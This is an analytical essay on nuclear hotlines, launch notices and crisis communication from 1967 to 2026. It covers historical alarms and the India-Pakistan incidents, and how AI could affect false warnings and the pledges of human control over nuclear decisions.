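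According to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, thought the message had made a big impression on the Russians. That is believable, and the message may have made the later exchanges easier. But nothing in the published record shows that Kosygin had been about to act on a misunderstanding, so we cannot tell how large a risk the message lowered.

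On June 10 Kosygin used the same link to threaten that unless Israeli forces stopped advancing in Syria within hours, the Soviet Union would take steps "including military." Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it contained those words. Johnson sent a calm reply. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, Johnson also approved McNamara's suggestion to turn the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the turn to Moscow immediately. The fleet's turn therefore let Johnson show firmness without putting threats in his messages.

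Tension fell as the fighting in Syria died down. The hotline, which carried six messages in a little over three hours, helped by letting Johnson tell Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and ask him to press the Syrians. But it had also delivered the ultimatum that made the morning so tense. Simon and Simon credit the outcome mostly to the level-headed American response.

They conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, partly because it can move faster than the rest of diplomacy. On June 6 Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal of forces, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. By then the Soviet delegate in New York had agreed to a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which Thompson thought Kosygin had come to regret. On June 10 a KGB officer in Washington had instructions to find out how the Americans would respond to a Soviet intervention, but his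 lunch with an American official came too late to affect the leaders' exchange.

Even the form of address caused trouble. American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier and were told "Comrade Kosygin," so Johnson's first message began that way. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, said the Russians wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

### The Soviet protest of November 1979

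Nobody used the hotline to explain the NORAD alarm of November 9, 1979, in which test data appeared on live warning displays. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of it from reports and complained to President Carter through Dobrynin several days later. In the *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), he called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents.

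This was a reasonable question, and the American government had some reassuring facts to offer. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* describes for NATO allies how quickly officers had dismissed the alarm, without raising the alert level of any nuclear forces.

But many officials in Washington saw Brezhnev's protest as propaganda. NATO was due to decide the following month whether to put new American nuclear missiles in Europe, and a memorandum to Zbigniew Brzezinski, published by the Office of the Historian, warned that a "Soviet campaign" over the alarm might affect the decision. Pentagon officials thought one draft of the reply was much too soft. According to the National Security Archive, the approved version included the phrase "inaccurate and unacceptable," which the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman considered gratuitously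 insulting.

In his memorandum of November 16, Shulman argued that it made little sense to look for a hidden political purpose, since the Americans would also have been concerned to hear that a false alert in the Soviet Union had sent up a dozen planes. He was probably right, but Brezhnev could have been both truly worried and happy to embarrass NATO.

The exchange came too late to correct any belief during the alarm, and there is no sign that it changed how either side ran its warning system. The attempt to repair trust went badly. The United States would have lost little by explaining the alarm earlier, and its explanation might have been harder to dismiss as a response to pressure.

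### Able Archer and the return to talks, 1983–1985

Soviet leaders had worried about a surprise attack for some time before NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise in November 1983. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). In June 1983 Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, told the veteran American diplomat Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" and might reach it through miscalculation, according to Harriman's notes of the meeting, which the National Security Archive published in 2013.

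As part of RYaN, the KGB's search for signs of an attack, Soviet agents in Britain had to watch for rising demand at blood banks, according to the London think tank Chatham House. Rising demand might mean that the government was expecting casualties, but it could equally reflect a road accident or an advertising campaign.

In 1983, the Able Archer exercise rehearsed NATO's procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It used new procedures that year, including consultations with teams in Washington and London, and participants sometimes mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes." The National Security Archive notes that these features matched official Soviet indicators of an attack. Some Soviet aircraft in Eastern Europe went on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, advised against raising the alert of Western forces in response. A later report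 quoted by Chatham House found that he "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance."

The historian Simon Miles disputes that this brought the world close to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), based largely on archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, he argues that Soviet-bloc intelligence followed the maneuvers and recognized them as an exercise. RYaN was still being built up, so it could hardly have led Soviet leaders to believe that an attack was beginning. He traces much of the story to later recollections and a few Western sources.

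The documents published by the National Security Archive partly answer this challenge. They show that senior people in the Soviet military, intelligence services and Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that an exercise might hide a first strike. That is good evidence of a general fear in 1983, but it does not show that Soviet leaders thought on any particular night in November that missiles were coming. Miles has the better case on that narrower question. If he is right, diplomacy also had less to avert. No public record shows that either government contacted the other about the exercise while it was under way.

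Communication mattered more after the 1983 war scare than during it. On November 18 President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In a televised speech in January 1984 he spoke of common interests and called for dialogue. Some historians see the scare as a turning point in his thinking. But Reagan had met privately with Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in February 1983, and Secretary of State George Shultz had been pressing for more contact since early that year. The scare may have strengthened Reagan's existing inclination toward dialogue.

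The results also took a long time. Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. The two governments agreed in January 1985 to start new nuclear arms talks, which opened that March. The Soviet Union had changed leaders twice by the time Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva that November, two years after Able Archer. The two men declared jointly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought."

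### Notice that did not arrive and a call that nobody made

The clearest failure of advance warning involved the Norwegian rocket of January 1995. Norway had notified the Russian government several weeks before the launch, but nobody had told the radar crew. As with the American signals to submarines in 1962, the message reached the receiving country but not the people there who needed it.

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile from one of its bases into Pakistan. It sent Pakistan no message while one could still have been useful. The missile hit the ground near the town of Mian Channu about seven minutes after launch. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military described the incident publicly the next day. On March 11 India admitted that the missile was its own and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It later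 dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

The Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline between their directors general of military operations. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used it, and Bloomberg reported the same, citing unnamed sources. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something about the Indian launch looked wrong. India has not published a record of a call.

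India might not have been able to call Pakistan before the missile landed, because officers at the base would first have had to report the accident to New Delhi. But it could have called before Pakistan decided how to respond, when the danger was greater. For two days Pakistan had to rely mainly on its own judgment that a single missile with no warhead, launched in a time of relative calm, was probably a mistake. It would have been much harder to reach that conclusion about a launch during fighting.

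### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Such fighting came three years later, after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on April 22, 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 India struck what it called terrorist sites across the border. Over the next three days both countries used drones, missiles and artillery, and by May 10 they were hitting each other's air bases.

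India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said that he had tried to reach his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain them, but that Pakistan had turned him down and said a severe response was coming. Pakistan's military spokesman gave much the same account, but described the contact as an Indian request for a ceasefire, which Pakistan would answer only after it had retaliated. The line was working, but Pakistan did not want to settle anything yet.

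The Pakistani director general called Ghai at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on May 10, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and credited American mediation. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

The two governments disagree about who deserves credit for the ceasefire. Pakistan thanked Trump and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India insists that the two militaries reached the agreement without a mediator, and that Pakistan asked for it after Indian strikes on its bases. But Indian officials acknowledge that Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Indian leaders, and the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, has said that Rubio passed on Pakistan's readiness to talk. Both governments have domestic reasons to tell only part of this story. Most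 likely, American calls helped bring the two sides to talk, and the militaries then used their hotline to agree on when the shooting would stop.

There is no public evidence that nuclear use was imminent. Pakistan's military said on May 10 that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees its nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then denied that any meeting had taken place. The contradiction was presumably either a deliberate signal or the result of confusion, and an Indian analyst trying to judge Pakistan's intentions that day would have had both statements to consider. The contacts ended a conventional war that could have become more dangerous, though they may not have prevented a nuclear one.

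### How much credit diplomacy deserves

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, credit bilateral communication with helping to keep Cold War proxy conflicts from growing into a war between the great powers, along with decision times measured in hours, some distance between the patrons and their proxies, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. The Cuban Missile Crisis fits this explanation well. Khrushchev's letter took half a day to reach Kennedy, which would have been too slow in an alarm lasting half an hour, but it was still useful because Kennedy had not decided to attack.

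Records from June 1967 give a rough idea of how quickly leaders could communicate directly. The Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and the documents published with Martin's telegram list the sending and receiving times of eight hotline messages from June 6 to 8. Johnson had a translation of each of Kosygin's messages 8 to 43 minutes after transmission began. Johnson's messages arrived in Moscow 24 to 43 minutes after he approved the text.

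If an American president had asked Moscow about a missile warning, and both messages had traveled at the fastest of these speeds, the answer would have arrived 32 minutes later, not counting the time Soviet leaders needed to translate the question, discuss it and write a reply. A Soviet land-based missile would have arrived in about 30 minutes. Modern equipment sends text much faster, but people still have to find the right leader, agree on an answer and translate it. On Blair's timetable, the president would have about seven minutes to decide.

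Even a fast denial would be weak evidence of innocence, because a guilty government would probably deny the attack too. In the earlier illustration, a single sensor alarm during a crisis meant a 91 percent chance of attack. Suppose an innocent government would deny the attack in 99 percent of cases and a guilty one in 90 percent. A denial would then lower the chance of attack only to about 90 percent.

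An explanation that the alarmed side can check is far more useful. Examples are a launch notice filed weeks earlier that matches the time and place of the signal, or a request to look at where the carriers are. If such an explanation were available in half of false alarms but in only 1 percent of real attacks, finding one would reduce the chance of attack from 91 percent to about 17 percent. A crew that already had the launch notice could also use it without translation or a conversation between leaders.

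Contact in quieter times can also help by changing what officers expect. If better relations led them, correctly, to put the chance of an attack in a given hour at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would mean about a 9 percent chance of attack. This may be part of why the 1995 alarm ended well, but that is hard to prove because nobody recorded what Yeltsin thought the odds were. Lower expectations also help only if they are correct. If an enemy had cultivated good relations as cover for an attack, the same officers would dismiss a real warning.

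## Hotlines, launch notices and pledges of human control

Governments have agreed to set up channels for urgent messages, to announce missile tests in advance and, more recently, to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The oldest and most detailed of these agreements are between Washington and Moscow. Most predate the current wave of AI. Their usefulness during a false warning depends on how quickly a message arrives and whether the recipients have reason to believe it.

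### The hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between them had been slow. In the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government promised to keep the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. A State Department account, *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, describes the first link as a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow writes in Russian and Washington in English, so the government receiving a message translates it.

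The hotline has never carried voices, although films show it as a red telephone. Craig Bell, who ran the American end from 2004 to 2008, explained why to Richardson (2009), in *The Hotline*. He said that angry people say things on the telephone that they later regret, and that an interpreter hears each sentence only once and conveys just 80 to 85 percent of it. Writing makes people stop and choose their words, and a translator can reread the original. Bell was partly defending his staff's craft, since they were translators, but he had also interpreted voice calls himself. During Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, he interpreted between the top American and Russian military officers on a separate line, and had to correct the Russian interpreter to prevent misunderstandings.

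Since January 2008 the hotline has worked by email over satellite and fiber circuits. In Bell's time a translator and a communicator were always on duty and tested the link every hour. The translator's first draft went to the president immediately, and colleagues checked it afterwards. Delivery is now almost instant, so people cause nearly all the remaining delay.

Messages sent over the hotline can also be confrontational. Miller notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) that Henry Kissinger used it during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter said he sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

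### Duties to report and to give notice

In September 1971 the two governments signed what is usually called the accidents agreement. It requires each to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, but only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must also report any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The hotline is the main channel for these messages.

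The clause on unidentified objects is the closest these treaties come to dealing with a false warning, but it leaves each government to judge when the duty applies. It probably did not apply to the NORAD alarm of November 1979, because the sensors had detected nothing. AI could also make the clause less useful. If a classifier labels a harmless object as a missile with 99 percent confidence, the officers may not regard the object as unidentified, and so may not ask about it. The wording on interference is more useful today, since it would cover an attempt to feed false data into a warning system.

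The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed to set up in 1987, handle more routine messages. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, they exchange the notices that arms control agreements require and have no role in managing crises. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had promoted the idea, wanted the centers to have a broader role that included talks on nuclear doctrine. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on the narrower role.

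Either government may also send other messages through the centers. On September 11, 2001, American forces went on higher alert, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the center to tell Moscow about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia." Gottemoeller and Zhukov count this as a success. The message was sensible, but there is no sign that Russia was about to misread the alert, and President Putin had his own reasons to be helpful that day.

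The most useful notices for a warning crew come from the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* of May 1988, which covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The earlier accidents agreement had required notice only if the missile would leave the country's territory in the direction of the other party. Under the 1988 agreement, the launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. For a submarine launch, the notice may give the launch area as only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which protects the submarine but makes it harder to match the notice to a detection.

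The related *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. This is only a small share of the exercises the two countries hold.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extends launch notices to other countries, but it is not legally binding. More than 140 states have joined, promising yearly declarations about their missile and space programs and advance notice of launches, including the type of rocket, the launch area and the planned direction. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India belong, while China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American center received no notices under the Code in 2017 or 2018, but 66 in 2022, when it sent 114.

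### China, India and Pakistan

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and later added a defense telephone link, but getting someone to answer has been difficult. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that senior officials do not supervise. If so, a link between duty officers would require a bigger change in China than in Russia.

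The United States and China have no agreement like the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1988 on notifying each other of missile launches. China gave some notice of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, but apparently little before its submarine missile test in July 2026. China does have a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it has accepted the principle of giving notice.

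India and Pakistan have a hotline between their military operations chiefs, which they used to end the fighting of May 2025. In 2004 they agreed on another between their foreign ministries, but Miller cites a description of it as moribund. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests and keeps the launch sites and impact areas away from the border. It does not cover cruise missiles, such as the one India fired by accident in 2022. Every January, the two governments also exchange lists of their nuclear sites, which they have promised not to attack.

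### Asking a rival during an alarm

The best data on how quickly leaders could exchange messages during an alarm still come from June 1967. Johnson's first hotline message took 12 minutes from approval to arrival in Moscow, according to the notes on the document. By June 10 the operators were quicker. According to the Office of the Historian, a message from Kosygin left Moscow at 11:31 that morning and reached Washington three minutes later. Johnson had a translation at 11:43 and approved an answer at 11:54, which arrived at 11:59. The exchange took 28 minutes, not counting the time needed to translate the reply in Moscow.

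Suppose American satellites now report a Russian launch that has not happened. On Blair's schedule, the crews report at minute 4, a commander has briefed the president by minute 10, and the president has until minute 20 to order the silo missiles launched before warheads land. The first column of figures in the table is a guess at how fast the two leaders could exchange very short messages if both were ready. The second uses the pace of June 10, 1967, with 11 minutes to write each message and 9 to translate and deliver it, but with instant transmission. In the third, duty officers exchange fixed forms that need no translation, and the Russian officers take five minutes to check with their missile forces.

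| Minutes after the supposed launch | Leaders, very fast | Leaders, 1967 pace | Duty officers, fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans start on the question | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Question goes out | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Russians can read it | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Russians approve a reply | 19 | 41 | 10 |
| President has the reply | 21 | 50 | 11 |

Even leaders who act very quickly miss the deadline by a minute. If communication took as long as it did in 1967, the Russian president would be reading the question when the first warheads were due. Using the forms is much faster, mainly because the officers do not wait for the president's briefing, but it would still be too slow for a submarine missile that arrives in eight minutes.

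No form for asking whether a rival has launched is publicly known, although the two governments have had a protocol on urgent nuclear messages since the 1970s. Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose something similar for the five nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A government would send a special crisis notification through a network of centers, flagged so that the receiving government acted at once. The weak point is that a duty officer in Moscow, for example, might not know whether a submarine had fired, and might not dare to answer without permission from above.

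Asking is also risky, because it reveals that the Americans think they are under attack and may be about to retaliate. A Russian leader who knows that no missile has left Russia would then have reason to fear an American launch and might put Russian forces on alert, or worse. The Americans should therefore probably say what their sensors have reported and that they have not launched anything. Even a late answer could help, because a president who expects one may be more willing to wait, and American submarines could retaliate later in any case.

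### Why believe the answer

Even a timely answer may be a lie. In the earlier example, a bare denial lowered the estimated chance of attack only from 91 to 90 percent, while an explanation that officers could check, such as a launch notice, lowered it to about 17 percent. An attacker could file a false notice, but the notice would explain only the few missiles it described, and it would stop being convincing once their paths left the announced area.

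However, launch notices help only with real launches. Nobody can give advance notice of sunlight on a cloud, a faulty chip or a phantom missile produced by a classifier. If nearly every test comes with a notice, a detection without one also looks more suspicious, even when it is an error. Better compliance would therefore help with alarms like the one in 1995 but could slightly worsen those caused by faults in the warning system. Giving notice is still worthwhile, since real launches are much more common than convincing faults, but crews need some other help with the faults.

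In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and share data on missile and space launches detected by each country's systems. The two countries had already tried this in Colorado at the turn of the millennium, when both governments worried that computers would mishandle the date. If the Russian system reported American missiles, a Russian officer could check whether the American screens showed a launch and ask the American officer at the next desk.

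The Moscow center never opened. The first obstacles were disputes over who would be liable for damage and whether Russia could tax American equipment. These were minor compared with the center's purpose, but the negotiators did not settle them while relations were good. Missile defense then became a source of conflict, and later attempts to revive the plan failed. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, military cooperation of this kind had little chance.

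Even a working center could not have provided certainty, because a country launching an attack could remove its own missiles from the data it shared. Suppose that the shared data correctly show nothing in 95 percent of false alarms, and that an attacker can fake an empty screen 20 percent of the time. An empty screen would then lower the chance of attack from 91 percent to about 68 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a denial, mainly because an empty screen is difficult to fake. Officers who have compared the two countries' data every day for years would probably notice if the feed stopped or looked odd.

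AI may erode that advantage, because software that can imitate ordinary sensor data would make it easier to produce a false feed. The attacker would have a harder time controlling data from a country outside the dispute, which is a reason to include more than two governments.

### What AI changes about the links

Cloning Putin's voice or imitating his style would not get an impostor onto the hotline, because its security depends on physical possession of a key. Under the 1963 agreement, each side prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other side's embassy in its own capital, which delivered them to the terminal back home. A message that decoded properly had almost certainly come from the right terminal. The risk reduction centers adopted a similar method in 1987, using random data on floppy disks.

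Less formal channels are much weaker. In 2018 President Trump said he had given the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, a direct telephone number. Miller calls this a kind of private hotline with none of the usual protections. A hoaxer alarmed Pakistan in 2008 without AI, and a cloned voice on such a number would be harder to doubt. An impostor could also claim that the official link had failed and ask an official to switch to another line. The safest response is to try the official link first, which takes seconds if its operators test it every hour.

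The keys show only which terminal sent a message, not whether the text is true or whether a deepfake or false intelligence report had misled the leader who approved it. Miller also warns that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive.

Machine translation could save several minutes. In the very fast case above, if software translated each message instantly and delivery took a minute, the president would have the reply at minute 18, just inside the deadline. Presidents have acted on rough drafts before. On June 8, 1967, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Johnson received a first translation at 10:31 a.m., but the official one was not ready until 12:35 p.m. Modern software would probably do better than a tired translator on a simple text, but its errors could be harder to notice because a fluent sentence with a missing "not" can look correct.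 The present practice of sending a quick draft and checking it immediately would also work with a machine draft, provided a human translator stays on duty to check it.

Any time saved could be lost if AI speeds up the crisis itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that competition in military AI would leave leaders less time to decide. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) argues that nuclear powers should use AI to create time for checking and should strengthen crisis channels that deal with AI. For instance, a government could use such a channel to warn a rival that a software fault had caused a strange movement of forces. It would have to admit a fault in its nuclear forces, which neither Washington nor Moscow has found easy.

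CATALINK is the best-known proposal for a new link. Its designers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, want to give leaders of several countries a simple device for sending secure text messages. The messages would travel over a network with many alternative routes, so they could get through when ordinary communications failed. The designs would be public, so each government could inspect them and build its own equipment instead of trusting a rival's.

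CATALINK would help with two problems in the present links. Most connect only two capitals, while a crisis over Taiwan or Kashmir could involve three or four nuclear powers. The links may also not survive a war. Miller quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who wrote in 1991 that the hotline lacked the endurance to connect the two capitals throughout a nuclear exchange. But CATALINK would do little about the delays in the timed example, which come from drafting, checking and deciding. No government is publicly known to have adopted it.

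### What operates in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's limits for a year. Russia said it would stay within them as long as the United States did.

The expiry did not end the links, because the hotline, the accidents agreement, the risk reduction centers and the agreements on launches and exercises have no expiry date. Either side can leave the 1987 and 1988 agreements with 12 months' notice, but neither appears to have given it. In November 2024 Russia used the risk reduction channel to warn Washington about 30 minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. The 1988 agreement did not require the warning,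 because the missile was not intercontinental. Russia evidently wanted nobody to mistake the launch for a nuclear attack, even while it was threatening the West.

Other notices had stopped long before the treaty expired. Gottemoeller and Zhukov count 1,182 American and 891 Russian notices under New START in 2022, many of them about the movement and status of missiles and bombers. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the United States stopped sending its own notices that June. Launch notices continued, so the loss affects strategic warning more than tactical warning. An analyst who sees a bomber missing from its base can no longer look up where it has gone, so a false report of dispersal is harder to disprove.

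| Arrangement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US-Russian hotline and accidents agreement | In force, no end date |
| Risk reduction centers, launch and exercise notices | In force; Russia used the channel in 2024 |
| New START notices | Stopped in 2023; treaty expired in 2026 |
| US-Russian center for warning data | Never opened |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Active, but without China and Pakistan |
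| US-China hotline | Exists, but has no launch agreement to go with it |
| India-Pakistan military hotline | Working in May 2025 |
| CATALINK | Proposal |

Secrecy about the links leaves some doubt about how well they work. Bell would not say whether presidents had used the hotline in his time.

In August 2026 the United States and some 40 other states called for at least 24 hours' notice of launches of intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and space rockets. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the call as untenable, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This makes a wider notification system less likely soon, but it does not mean Russia has abandoned the 1988 agreement, which already requires it to give the United States such notice of its strategic missile launches.

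Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported the same month that the two countries had no dialogue on arms control. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A joint position from the three leaders is new and useful, but it gives a warning crew no information for checking an alarm.

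### Pledges of human control

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) link the statement to a 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France. As Jensen and colleagues note, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some promise of this kind, the exceptions being Israel and North Korea.

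Some pledges cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that goes into it. The difference matters because a false warning would be part of that information. The table uses the wording collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | What it has promised | Does this cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
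| United States, Britain, France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on use; endorsed a 2024 summit document with the Western wording | Yes, through that document |
| China | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and of weapons systems generally | Not clearly |
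| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | Not clearly |
| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

The Trump administration repeated the American promise of human control in May 2026, including the word "informing." If governments took that word seriously, it could require a person to check software-generated reports of an attack before they reach the president, but governments have not agreed on what it means. The Pentagon's definition of a human in the loop concerns a person selecting and authorizing targets, and is hard to apply to a satellite image or an intelligence summary. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

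Leaving the decision to a human does not help much if that person believes a false report. People made every decision in the case of the Chinese ship and in the human part of Tao's experiment, but false information from AI still misled some of them. A president who approved a launch after a mistaken briefing would still have kept the Biden-Xi promise. The Arms Control Association, in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient." New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes the Biden-Xi statement as an easy agreement to reach, since leaders were unlikely to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons anyway.

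That last criticism may be too confident. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "Dead Hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and argue that automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, because it might fear that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. A pledge makes that choice harder to defend in public and gives officials who oppose it something to cite. The US Congress has written into law a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

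Keeping a person in the process also rules out one especially dangerous outcome, in which one program reports an attack and another launches a response with nobody able to object. Petrov could doubt the Soviet computer only because the system left a decision to a person. But outsiders cannot verify a promise of human control. Inspectors can count missiles, whereas software that recommends a launch may look much the same as software that orders one, and a government could replace one with the other overnight.

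A United Nations vote showed how far the nuclear powers are from a binding pledge of human control. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, calling for human control and oversight of those systems. Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against it, and more than 40 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those that voted against it, although all four say they keep humans in control.

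The Western opponents broadly held that their own commitments already dealt with the danger and that the text gave too little weight to how AI could make these systems safer. The second point has some merit, because better software could reduce false alarms. Russia had explained part of its position in earlier comments to the UN on military AI in general, where, according to the Arms Control Association, it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. This is a fair objection to a treaty, but General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and governments could agree on definitions.

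Governments could start by specifying what "informing" a decision requires. Higgins suggests that decision-makers should always be able to check an AI's conclusion against independent sources, and that warning systems should still work with the AI switched off. A government could promise both without revealing how its software works. It could also promise that any alert reaching its leader would show which parts came from AI and whether a person had looked at the original sensor data. Rivals could verify these promises no more easily than the present ones, but the government's own officers could check them, and they are the people most likely to be able to stop a false warning.
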